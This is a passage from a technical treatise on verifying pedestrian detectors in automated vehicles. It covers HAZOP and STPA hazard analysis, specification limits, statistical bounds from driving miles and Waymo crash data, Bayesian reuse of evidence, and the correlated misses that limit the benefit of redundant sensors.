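The chemical industry developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) for pipework. A team of experts takes each flow in the plant and combines it with guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse". "No flow" or "more pressure" then prompts the team to look for causes and consequences. In a driving system the flows carry information. Oliver Zendel and colleagues applied the technique to computer vision in a checklist called CV-HAZOP (2015), and Molloy and McDermid adapted the guide words to the output of a vehicle's perception system. For a pedestrian detector, their list gives deviations like these:

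| Guide word | Deviation |
|---|---|
| No | The skateboarder is missing from the output |
| Less | The detector reports two people in a group of four |
| As well as | It reports a person where there is only a shadow |
| Other than | It classes the skateboarder as a static object |
| Reverse | It reports someone walking away who is walking towards the car |
| Late | It finds the skateboarder when braking can no longer help |
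| Intermittent | It finds her in some images and not in others, or her class keeps changing |

Molloy and McDermid added "intermittent" to the classical guide words because of malfunctions in real perception systems. They illustrate it with the Tempe crash, in which the system repeatedly changed its classification of the victim. They also use Tempe as an example of "late", saying that the system identified the victim as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before impact. According to the NTSB's record, the system never identified the victim as a pedestrian. It did predict a collision course 1.2 seconds before impact, so Tempe is still an example of "late".

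Molloy and McDermid tried a hazard analysis in which a team works through one driving scenario at a time. They applied it to a camera that keeps a car in its lane and a radar that maintains the car's distance from the vehicle ahead. If the camera does not recognise the lane markings, they list four possible causes: a malfunctioning camera, incorrect interpretation of the camera data, a value out of range, and environmental factors that obscure the markings. Much the same causes recur in many rows of their tables. "Incorrect interpretation of camera data" covers every mistake the network can make, and the analysis does not break these mistakes down further, as a detector's developer would need it to.

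Molloy and McDermid anticipate the objection that competent designers would find such problems anyway, and reply that the problems keep turning up in cars on the road. In one of their examples, a Tesla mistook the moon for an amber traffic light. The method can also produce useful requirements without insight into the network. For instance, if a forward-facing radar reports a negative distance to the vehicle in front, the software can reject the value, because it would place that vehicle behind the sensor, which is physically impossible. They also hope that much of the work can be reused, as in civil aviation, where engineers keep lists of known hazards for standard functions and extend them for new designs.

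Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022) extended the guide words to the development of the network in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*. They studied an underwater vehicle that uses a YOLO detector to find its dock, and applied the guide words at three levels: the whole system, the life cycle of the network, and the network's interior. At the life-cycle level, "less" means too little data and "part of" means an incomplete structure or setting. They traced low accuracy to labelling mistakes and to missing or incomplete data, all of which a developer can look for.

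A team that applies "less data" to a pedestrian detector could notice that the training set contains few fast-moving people, but again only if someone thinks of speed. The remedies are also less specific than the causes. One remedy in this HAZOP study is a classifier reliability "for critical objects" greater than X, but Qi and colleagues give no value for X.

### Scenarios proposed by language models

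Worksheets and guide words depend on what the analysts can think of, so researchers have begun to use language models for additional ideas. Hüger's six risk slices, for instance, began as suggestions from a language model.

Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, automated more of the process on an ordinary laptop. One model takes the system's requirements and a description of its surroundings and generates a scenario. A second model assesses the scenario against set criteria so that it can be refined, and a simulator runs the result. If the scores show an edge case, the program generates similar scenarios; otherwise it tries something new. Finally, it groups the results to find conditions under which the system tends to fail. Hodge and colleagues report that the framework found more edge cases and hazards than the baseline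 methods.

Their scenarios arrange obstacles, waypoints and goals, which is enough to test a robot's navigation. A test of a pedestrian detector would also need realistic images of the skateboarder, and the experiments with synthetic fog suggest that the result could depend heavily on how the simulator renders them. Language models do help with the problem of the forgotten factor. Their training text covers skateboards, stilts and carnival floats, and they can propose hundreds of unusual road users in minutes. The resulting list may still be incomplete, however, and it is not evidence of how often such road users appear.

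### Systems-theoretic process analysis

The methods described so far mostly look for departures from a system's design. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control, so it also covers accidents in which every part works as intended. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) divides the analysis into five steps. Analysts define the accidents they want to prevent, draw the system as loops of commands and feedback, identify unsafe commands, look for scenarios that could lead to those commands, and derive safety requirements.

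A command can be unsafe in four ways. For the command to brake, they might look like this:

| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| It is missing | The planner does not brake because the detector has omitted the skateboarder |
| It is present when it should not be | The car brakes hard for a shadow with a lorry close behind |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The car starts to brake a second after predicting a collision |
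| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The car releases the brakes when the detector loses sight of a person still in the road |

The third row describes what happened in Tempe, where Uber's software held back emergency braking for one second. An analyst working through this row would have had to look for anything that could delay the braking command, and this delay was written into the program. Uber's engineers already knew about it, so the analysis would mainly have required them to explain how the operator was supposed to step in without an alert.

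The rule that erased the pedestrian's past positions whenever her class changed would have been harder to find, because it would have shown up only in a diagram detailed enough to include the tracking software's memory. It is not known whether Uber's team would have drawn one. Still, STPA would have given them a better chance of finding it than an FMEA that begins with a broken component. The same applies to the rule that made Waymo's taxis set off too early beside school buses, though Waymo would have had to repeat the analysis after changing its prediction software.

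For the skateboarder, STPA identifies the missing braking command, traces it to the missing detection, and then reaches the same open question as the other methods. The survey by Qi and colleagues suggests that few analysts have gone further. They selected 31 papers on STPA for learning systems from 144 candidates. Only two of the 31 covered the system's development as well as its operation, and none examined the network's internals.

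Their own extension, DeepSTPA, does both. They demonstrated it on an emergency brake controlled by a reinforcement-learning agent, a network that learns when to brake from rewards in simulation. The analysis identified developer errors, such as an incomplete reward function, and weaknesses in individual layers, such as filters that pass on too little information because they are too large or move across the input in overly wide steps. A pedestrian detector can have similar weaknesses, as the earlier YOLO models did when their training gave some small objects no positive examples. An engineer can check for these problems, but the remedies in the study include general good practice, such as artificially varying the training data, and a developer who follows them still cannot tell which pedestrians the detector will miss.

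In the same study, Qi and colleagues compare DeepSTPA with ordinary STPA. They took their STPA baseline and criteria from Sun, Li and Zio, who compared HAZOP, FMEA, STPA and a fourth method, FRAM, on emergency braking systems in 2021. Qi and colleagues judged that ordinary STPA identifies hazards "partially" and DeepSTPA "comprehensively", but that DeepSTPA takes more time and effort. They were rating their own method, and a larger diagram almost inevitably yields more entries. None of the six criteria covers whether the listed causes occur on the road. Molloy and McDermid see merit in STPA for the whole vehicle but prefer guide words for sensing, where the task is to process information. This division is sensible for a detector and the software around it.

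### Controllability without a driver

The ratings that follow a hazard analysis also fit driverless cars poorly. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) point out in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* that the controllability classes C0 to C3 assume an attentive driver who can still prevent the harm. Without a driver, the cautious choice is to rate every hazard C3. Severity and exposure alone then determine the ASIL, so even an excellent backup system doesn't change the rating.

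Shinde and colleagues, half of whom work for the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, propose two supplements. "Transferability" measures how reliably the vehicle can hand over to a fallback and reach a safe state in time, in classes from T0 (best) to T3. "Predictability" measures how well other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do. They also compare the class the designers claim with the class the evidence supports under particular conditions. For example, a truck designed to pull onto the hard shoulder may not be able to where the shoulder is blocked. If the supported class is two worse than the claimed one, the claim is invalid for those conditions unless the company changes the design or the operational design domain.

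This is a reasonable way to rate a failed computer or a dead camera. It helps less with a missed pedestrian, because a fallback takes over only after the system detects a failure. When the detector misses the skateboarder, it still returns a valid list, just with one entry too few, so no component reports a fault and a fallback in class T0 never starts.

### Is a lack of explainability a hazard?

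A 2026 hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) of neural networks shows how easy it is to confuse causes with hazards. In it, Pavlitska et al. rated five limitations of networks used for camera perception: poor generalisation, high computing demand, lack of explainability, implausible outputs and lack of robustness. They combined the HARA with a threat analysis, which examines how an attacker could exploit the same weaknesses.

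Their table lists a separate hazard for lack of explainability: developers cannot validate or debug the model, so failure modes stay hidden during operation. This hazard is rated C3 for controllability because the driver would be unaware of the malfunction. The text, however, describes lack of explainability as "not directly hazardous".

Lack of explainability does not belong in a list of vehicle-level hazards. Suppose two cars have detectors whose outputs always match when given the same image, but the engineers fully understand one detector and do not understand the other. Both cars brake for the same people and miss the same people, so there is no situation on the road in which the missing explanation injures anyone, and no severity to rate. Lack of explainability does make it harder to find the causes of misses before the car is sold and to argue afterwards that none are left. It therefore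 belongs in the safety argument or among the reasons why causes stay hidden.

Other rows also mix the levels. Poor generalisation, slow computation and lack of robustness can all lead to the same hazard, a car that does not brake or steer away in time. Implausible outputs lead to a second hazard, a manoeuvre for no reason. The five rows therefore describe about two vehicle-level hazards, and an engineer who rates each cause separately may assign different integrity levels to the same failure to brake. The controllability ratings are also based on different kinds of car. Implausible outputs are rated C2 because a driver may regain control, while lack of robustness is rated C3 because highly automated cars have no driver to fall back on.

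Pavlitska et al. acknowledge that they based the ratings on their own judgement, without incident data or a panel of experts. The five limitations are still useful prompts when looking for causes. The threat analysis adds the possibility of an attacker deliberately presenting a car with an object its network has never seen.

### A specification made of examples

Most of these methods treat a failure as a departure from what the designers intended, so they need a written specification of that intent. Drawing on earlier work by Spanfelner and colleagues, Salay and colleagues ask, "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" They argue that a detector cannot have the complete specification that ISO 26262 assumes, because a training set takes the place of the specification and is necessarily incomplete.

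They answer that some levels can still have a complete requirement. "Identify pedestrians" is abstract but complete, and engineers can trace it to the hazard it is meant to prevent. Developers can also set requirements for the training data, such as 5,000 images of people moving at between 3 and 10 m/s, which a reviewer could count. This would be a good response to the skateboarder example, but it would not specify how the trained detector must behave.

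Salay and colleagues also suggest partial specifications, such as a rule that a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet (2.7 metres) tall, which software can use to discard false positives. Such rules need care because they can also discard correct detections. A rule that pedestrians move at less than 3 m/s would remove some false positives, but would also remove fast skateboarders the network had correctly detected.

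Psychological research suggests that rules can only partly define everyday human categories, which also need examples. If so, the gap in the specification comes from the task, and a programmer who tried to define "pedestrian" by hand would face the same gap. Machine learning may then be the only practical way to build the detection function.

Without a full specification, many established checks lose their footing. Salay and colleagues went through the software techniques in the 2011 edition of ISO 26262. Of the 75 techniques, 34 apply to individual software units, and they sorted these by whether they suit a learned component:

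| Suitability | Examples |
|---|---|
| Directly applicable | Testing boundary values, guessing likely errors, injecting faults |
| Applicable if adapted | Walk-through, in which reviewers go through the program step by step |
| Not applicable | Ban on multiple uses of a variable name |

About 40% of the rules were not applicable. This percentage alone does not measure how much safety is lost, because dropping a rule about variable names does no harm if a network has none. Salay and colleagues recommend keeping the intent of such rules, for example by requiring some accepted technique that makes the implementation clearer.

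The first row may be too generous. An engineer can test boundary values for a speed sensor by trying readings just below and just above the permitted maximum, but nobody knows where the boundary of "pedestrian" lies for a pedestrian detector. Salay and colleagues also found that most of the highly recommended techniques that carry over directly belong to the lower integrity levels, while a driverless car's pedestrian detector is likely to need ASIL D.

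Participants in the Swedish workshops came to similar conclusions. Borg and colleagues gave them the example of a camera that detects animals on the road, and they could not say what complete test coverage would mean for a network or which accuracy measure belongs in its requirements. Representatives of car and truck makers wondered to what extent images taken from a car could be used to train a detector mounted higher up in a truck. Borg and colleagues also reviewed 64 papers on verifying learned systems and found none that proposed a solution to the problem of specifying requirements.

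In a 2017 survey of 49 practitioners, 29 said their organisations considered deep-learning systems particularly difficult to verify, and only 10 thought their organisations were well prepared. The respondents were volunteers from several industries and none called themselves an expert in machine learning, so the figures give only a rough indication of opinion. ISO/PAS 8800 has since given the industry a framework, but Hodge and colleagues note that it leaves open how developers can verify and quantify what it requires.

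### Fourteen safety concerns

If nobody can list all the images a detector gets wrong, engineers can at least list the reasons why it gets images wrong. Abrecht and colleagues, who work at Bosch, call these reasons safety concerns and define them as sources of functional insufficiencies. They expanded an earlier list of nine to fourteen, in four groups:

| Group | Safety concerns | Affects |
|---|---|---|
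| Open world | Limits to specifying the operational design domain; gaps in covering it with data; change over time | Any automated-driving component |
| Data | Leakage between training and test data; poor labels; bias; mismatch between the development data and the data in use | Deep learning |
| Network | Side effects of choices made in training; unreliable uncertainty estimates; brittleness; incomprehensibility | Deep learning |
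| Analysis | Mismatch between intention, specification and implementation; metrics that ignore danger; unknown behaviour in rare cases | Any automated-driving component |

Abrecht and colleagues argue for starting with these sources because the same wrong output can have different causes that need different remedies. The detector may miss one person because the training data lacked fast riders such as skateboarders, another because the annotators overlooked people in dark coats, and a third because someone has stuck an adversarial pattern on a wall. An FMEA would list all three in the same row, "detector omits a pedestrian". More images of fast riders would help with the first, relabelling with the second, and perhaps a second type of sensor with the third. A German research project used the original list to structure its safety argument. However, like guide words, the concerns come without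 rates, so an engineer who has dealt with all fourteen still does not know how many misses remain.

The last column only roughly separates the difficulties of deep learning from those of open traffic. It lists data mismatch as a deep-learning concern, although a new camera that delivers slightly different colours could also cause errors in a hand-written image program. It lists the mismatch between intention and implementation as general, but Abrecht and colleagues support this concern largely by pointing out that two trained networks can perform equally well by the same measure and still fail in completely different ways.

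The skateboarder shows the difference more clearly. Suppose a programmer had hand-coded a pedestrian detector with the line "ignore anything faster than 3 m/s". The car would also ignore skateboarders, because the programmer had not thought of them, and no development method protects against everything that can appear on a public road. But once someone pointed out the problem, a reviewer could find the line and raise the limit to 10 m/s. A trained network has no such line, and developers who retrain it with images of skateboarders have to test it again on all other pedestrians.

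## Driving statistics and the rarity of dangerous misses

A hazard analysis can identify a cause of misses, such as a fast skateboarder, but not how often they occur. To estimate that rate, a developer can let the vehicles drive and count how often something goes wrong. Rare failures take a great deal of driving to measure, and the result depends on what counts as one trial.

### Three million encounters

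Suppose a detector fails to find a pedestrian with the same unknown probability *p* in every encounter, independently of all other encounters. The probability of *n* encounters without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a clean record, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A thousand encounters without a failure support the claim that the detector fails in at most 0.3% of cases, and a claim of at most one failure per million encounters takes three million. A single failure raises the bound to 4.7/*n*, so the tester would need 4.7 million encounters to make the same claim.

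Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to road deaths in 2016 for RAND, a US research organisation. The American rate was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by that rate is 275 million miles (443 million km). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before a product went on sale. Larger fleets can now cover the distance sooner. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying its fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, at which rate it would take 16 months.

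Even 275 million miles without a death would show only that the vehicles are no worse than average drivers. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Koopman says that Waymo will need a billion miles before anyone can judge its effect on fatalities. This figure is reasonable under the formula, since average drivers would have about 11 deaths over that distance, and a fleet could have up to five and still show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower.

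The calculation also assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used", in the words of Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*.

### Images and people

A camera that takes ten images a second produces three million images in 83 hours, but these would support the one-in-a-million bound only if they were independent trials. Images of the same person are not independent. The woman at dusk, for example, scores about 0.28 in one image after another. If each pedestrian stays in view for five seconds, three million images show only 60,000 people. If the detector finds each person either in every image or in none, the developer has 60,000 trials, and the bound is one in 20,000.

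The same problem affects a measured miss rate. Take a detector that misses pedestrians in 5% of images, and suppose that ten misses in a row, or one second without a detection, are dangerous. If the misses are independent, the probability of ten in a row is

0.05¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹³

or one in ten trillion. If instead the detector finds 95% of people in every image and the other 5% in none, it never sees one pedestrian in twenty. A benchmark made of separate images would give both detectors the same miss rate.

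Real detectors lie somewhere between these extremes. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) represents missed detections with a two-state Markov chain, a model in which the chance of missing an object in the next image depends only on whether the detector found it in the present one. If *q* is the chance that another miss follows a miss, and the overall miss rate stays at 5%, the probability that the detector misses a person in ten given consecutive images is 0.05 × *q*⁹:

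| Chance that another miss follows a miss | Probability of ten misses in a row |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 1 in 10 trillion |
| 50% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 52 |
| 100% | 1 in 20 |

Motro and Ghosh (2019) argue in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* that detections at nearby moments are highly correlated, since they depend on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. In a KITTI example, a lidar detector misses a distant car for three time steps, probably because of the distance and because black surfaces absorb the laser light. Tracking software that treats misses as independent, with a 5% miss rate, would lower its estimated probability that the car exists from 99.9% to 11%, while software that models misses as persistent would lower it only to 87.5%. Wrongly assuming independence can therefore cause a vehicle to stop tracking a car that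 is still there.

Motro and Ghosh improved their tracking results only slightly by allowing for persistent misses. On a standard accuracy score, the results rose from 73.4 to 74.7 with a simple detector and from 86.4 to 86.6 with a strong one. The test covered 281 vehicles, and they do not report how long the misses lasted.

The number of consecutive misses that a vehicle can tolerate depends on its tracking software, speed and brakes. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example in which the tracker drops a stopped car ahead after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. A safety requirement for this vehicle would have to limit how often 14 misses occur in a row, and a limit on the miss rate per image does not do this.

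Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, propose converting error rates per image into rates of dangerous sequences, using a separate formula for each condition that causes errors. They treat errors in successive images as independent in rain, but not when the surface of an oncoming car reflects the laser badly, because that problem recurs in every image. The assumption about rain is open to question, because although individual drops change from image to image, a drop on the lens can stay for many seconds.

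To find out which row of the table applies, a developer needs continuous recordings with every person labelled, including those the detector missed. For each person within braking distance, the developer would note the longest run of misses and whether the detector found the person in time to brake. The share of misses followed by another miss gives *q*. If *q* is close to 5%, independence is a fair approximation for that condition. If it is close to 100%, the strength of the evidence depends on how many different people were recorded, and more images of the same people add almost nothing. A single value of *q* could obscure a small group whom the detector never finds, so the developer would also have to compare the runs by clothing, light and type of road user.

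### What the driverless fleets have achieved

Waymo publishes the largest set of driverless results. By the end of June 2026 its taxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas, leaving out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault:

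| Crashes | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| With a pedestrian, any injury | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| With a cyclist, any injury | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |

The counts in the top two rows are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals are calculated from those counts and treat the human rate as exact, so they leave out any error in the comparison. For example, Waymo raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32% of human drivers' injury crashes that are not reported to police, and that estimate could be wrong. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

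IIHS has checked the comparison independently. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read reports of automated vehicle crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, while human drivers in the same urban areas had 900,509 in 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%), and its injury crash rate was 81% lower.

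Teoh and colleagues had too few crashes to conclude much about pedestrians. They counted one Waymo crash with a pedestrian, which gives a rate 76% below the human rate, but the interval runs from 97% lower to 69% higher. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where it had only two crashes.

The size of the benefit depends heavily on the comparison group. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes accounts for part of the difference. Its weighting towards busy districts probably accounts for much of the rest, since Teoh and colleagues took the whole urban area. This weighting is fairer to taxis that work mostly in dense traffic, but it makes the result depend on a model of where crashes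 happen. Waymo has the lower crash rate with either comparison group, since its 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is still 55% below the average human rate of 1.49 that Teoh and colleagues found across the four cities.

Other critics object to using the average human driver as the benchmark. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and Teoh and colleagues caution that a crash rate below it does not make a vehicle "safe". A report from New York compared Waymo with the city's for-hire cars instead. According to the newsletter writer Andrew Miller, who rejects its conclusion, the report found fewer injury crashes overall for Waymo but a significantly higher rate of crashes with serious injury or death. Waymo says no public source gives crashes and mileage for taxis across a wide range of outcomes.

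About half of the Waymo vehicles in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were also empty, so fewer people could be hurt. The empty vehicles cannot explain why fewer pedestrians were injured.

Little comparable data exists for other companies. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that companies do not have to publish their mileage and that only Waymo does so voluntarily. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles’ blind spot* (2026) concludes that the industry has no common way to assess safety claims.

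### From crashes back to the detector

Waymo's record is strong evidence that its vehicles injure fewer people than average drivers on the streets where they operate. It describes the combined effect of cameras, lidar, radar, tracking, planning, cautious speeds and the reactions of other people. To get from there to the detector, an analyst would have to separate three factors:

crashes per mile = encounters per mile × misses per encounter × share of misses that end in a crash

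Waymo's record of seven crashes with injured pedestrians, or one per 39 million miles, fits very different rates of missed pedestrians equally well. If a taxi meets a pedestrian in its path every ten miles (an invented figure), there is one such crash per 3.9 million encounters. If one dangerous miss in ten ends in a crash, the perception system misses one pedestrian in 390,000. If only one in a thousand does, because another sensor, the tracker or the pedestrian's own caution prevents the rest, the system misses one in 3,900.

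Some of the seven crashes may not have involved a miss. Across all the automated vehicles that Teoh and colleagues examined, 20 of the more serious crashes involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected road user, and the automated vehicle was the striking vehicle in only three of them. In some of the others, the person ran or rode into the vehicle.

To measure the miss rate, a developer has to compare the detector's output with what was actually in the road. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe how to do this for a monitor that either lets the vehicle continue or intervenes. If the monitor lets the vehicle continue, later recordings can show whether that was right. If it brakes, the braking changes what happens next, and a safe outcome does not prove that braking was necessary. Analysts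 then have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, and their answer depends on the simulation.

### A new version or a new city

Fleet statistics take years to accumulate, and the software changes many times while they do. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases because splitting them into smaller groups would make the comparison less precise, and it notes that recent miles make up most of the total. This is a sensible way to measure the service's effect on road safety so far, but a safety argument for the next release needs evidence about that release.

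Frequent software updates limit how much driving each version gets. In a hypothetical schedule where Waymo installed a new version every four weeks, each would cover about 16 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have 3.4 crashes with serious injury, according to Waymo's benchmark. If the new version had none, the 3/*n* rule would give an upper bound of 0.9 times the human rate. Average drivers would have 0.17 deaths over the same distance, so a version with no deaths would be compatible with a rate up to 17 times as high as theirs.

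Miles driven before a software update can still count as evidence if the update leaves the relevant behaviour unchanged. That is hard to establish for a neural network and, as the school-bus recall showed, for the rules around it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires test evidence from the same software version. It describes reusing data from earlier versions of a learned component as probably infeasible, because nobody can explain the component's behaviour well enough.

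The same doubt arises when unchanged software is used in a new city. CleanTechnica quotes Waymo's result for Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious injury and Waymo had none. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have no such crashes 30% of the time. By the end of June 2026 the expected number had risen to about 1.9, and a clean record was still compatible with 1.6 times the human rate. Waymo's reduction in less serious crashes in Atlanta is statistically significant and more informative.

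In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, Waymo (2020) explains that it approves a specific configuration for a specific operational design domain, using hazard analysis, scenario tests and simulation as well as road driving. It had 74,000 driverless miles at the time, far too few to draw any conclusion about injuries, so the approval had to rest on the other evidence.

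### Carrying old evidence over

Bayesian statistics can combine such evidence with new miles. An assessor states how likely various failure rates seem before the test, then uses a formula to update these beliefs with the results. The weakness of this approach is that an optimistic starting belief can decide the outcome. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses a cautious version called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor makes only a limited statement of prior belief, and the method calculates the lowest confidence compatible with it.

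For example, an assessor might be 90% confident that a detector misses at most one pedestrian in ten million (*ε*) and want to show that it misses at most one in a million (*p*). The least favourable case is that the remaining 10% of belief sits on a rate just above one in a million, since a much worse detector would probably have failed already. After *n* clean encounters the confidence is

*θ* / [*θ* + (1 − *θ*) *e*^(−*n*(*p* − *ε*))]

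where *θ* is the initial confidence, here 0.9. It reaches 95% after 830,000 encounters instead of three million. With an initial confidence of 50%, it takes 3.3 million, so the method saves nothing. The whole saving therefore depends on good grounds for the 90%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which extends the method to records with a few failures, suggests finding them in simple safety subsystems that need no machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional means. A learned pedestrian detector has no comparable source of prior confidence.

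The formula still assumes that encounters are independent. Salako and Muhammad tested what happens when an assessor doubts this assumption. In their example, confidence first rose as failure-free results accumulated and then fell towards zero, because a long run without failures may only mean that conditions stayed easy. Assuming independence gave the most optimistic result. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies the same doubt to successive miles of driving.

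Salako and Muhammad found that records can also create false confidence if they list errors without distinguishing misses from false positives. They recommend calculating the confidence for every possible split of the errors between the two types and using the lowest value. Their results hold only between significant software updates, unless the assessor extends the model.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) makes such an extension for a change in driving conditions. In its example, a vehicle drives in a city through autumn and winter, then through spring and summer. The assessor is 80% confident that it fails in at most one in 10,000 scenarios in each period. The assessor is also 90% confident that the new period is no more dangerous than the old one, because the share of adverse scenarios falls from 14% to 9%. After 200 failure-free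 scenarios in the new period, the confidence that the vehicle fails in at most one in 1,000 is 84.4% without the old evidence and 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the winter. Those 1,000 old scenarios raise confidence about as much as 120 new ones would, and further old scenarios add less and less.

The eight-to-one exchange rate depends on the belief that the detector performs no worse in summer. Rain and darkness are rarer in summer, but skateboarders are more common, so a detector that misses skateboarders could do worse despite the better weather. The method also assumes that the software does not change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave updates to future work, so the method does not yet cover the changes that developers make every few weeks.

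Another approach weights test results by expected use. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combine an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs, with evidence of how reliably a classifier handles small variations of an input. In simplified form,

failure rate = Σ (share of inputs of kind *i*) × (failure rate for kind *i*)

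The earlier example of the street beside a skate park is a sum of this type with two kinds of pedestrian, where the share of skateboarders changed but the detector stayed the same. To deploy the system in a new city, a developer could keep the measured failure rates and replace the shares. After a software update, the developer could keep the shares but would have to measure the failure rates again.

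Adding up failure rates by category works only if the categories include everything that matters. The sum leaves out any category that nobody thought of, and a failure rate for "people on foot" carries over to a new city only if people there dress and move much as they did in the old one. Each rate also needs its own sample. To show that the detector misses at most one skateboarder in 1,000, the developer needs 3,000 different skateboarders without a miss. If one pedestrian in 10,000 is a skateboarder, the car would have to encounter 30 million pedestrians in ordinary driving to meet that many. Staged tests can supply them sooner, provided the staged skateboarders resemble those on the road. Dong and colleagues tried their methods on underwater and ground robots, and their model covers classification, whereas a pedestrian detector also has to find the person in the image.

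## Redundant sensors, runtime monitors and mathematical guarantees

Driving records and staged tests rarely show that a detector finds pedestrians reliably enough. Developers can also try to build a car that stays safe when the detector misses someone. A lidar may find a person the camera detector missed, or a runtime monitor may flag the detector's output as unreliable so that the car can slow down. Engineers can also prove which obstacles some simple detection methods will always find.

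### Why cars combine cameras, lidar and radar

Automated vehicles run cameras, lidar and radar in parallel for safety reasons, as *Roadmap on Signal Processing for Next Generation Measurement Systems* (2021) explains. The sensors rely on different physical effects and so have different weaknesses:

| Sensor | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Colour, texture and fine detail | Depends on light and gives only an estimate of distance |
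| Lidar | Accurate positions in three dimensions, day and night | Fog, rain and snow scatter the laser, and some surfaces absorb it |
| Radar | Distance and speed at long range in almost any weather | Direction about ten times less precise, and reflections can create ghost objects |

A lidar would not depend on street lighting to detect the woman at dusk, and a radar could measure how fast she is approaching. But her dark coat may also absorb much of the laser light, and then the camera and lidar would both miss her for the same reason.

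The benefit of a second channel, meaning a sensor with its own detector, depends on the rule for combining the outputs. Suppose each channel misses one person in 1,000 and reports a person in one of every 1,000 empty scenes, and all these errors are independent:

| The car brakes if | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| either of two channels reports a person | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500 |
| both of two channels report a person | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
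| at least two of three channels report a person | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 330,000 |

With two channels, fewer misses come at the price of more false alarms. A third channel allows the car to reduce both.

ISO 26262 lets engineers split a strict requirement between independent channels, which is known as ASIL decomposition. They can replace one ASIL D channel with two at ASIL B, or with one at C and one at A, if each can fulfil the requirement alone. To show independence in a brake controller, engineers would look for shared power supplies, wiring and memory. For two detectors, they also have to consider shared training images, labelling mistakes and weather. Running two copies of the same network on separate chips protects against a broken chip, but both copies give the woman the same score of 0.28.

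Even two channels that meet ASIL B come with no figure for how often both miss the same person.

### Misses with a shared cause

The probability that both channels miss a person is

P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(lidar misses, given that the camera has missed)

In the earlier example, two detectors each miss one person in 1,000. If a tenth of each detector's misses have a shared cause, the second detector misses about one in 10 of the people the first one misses, rather than one in 1,000. The rate at which both miss the same person rises from one in a million to one in 10,000.

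Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, express the same relationship with the correlation *ρ*, which is 0 for independent misses and 1 for channels that always miss together. For two channels with the same miss rate *p*,

P(both miss) = *p*² + *ρ p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 1/1,000, this gives:

| Correlation | Both channels miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
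| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 3,300 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 1,700 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 between the channels' misses removes most of the benefit of independence. Correlation also reduces the gain from better detectors. If both channels' miss rates halve, the joint miss rate falls to a quarter when the misses are independent, but only to about half when their correlation stays at 0.1.

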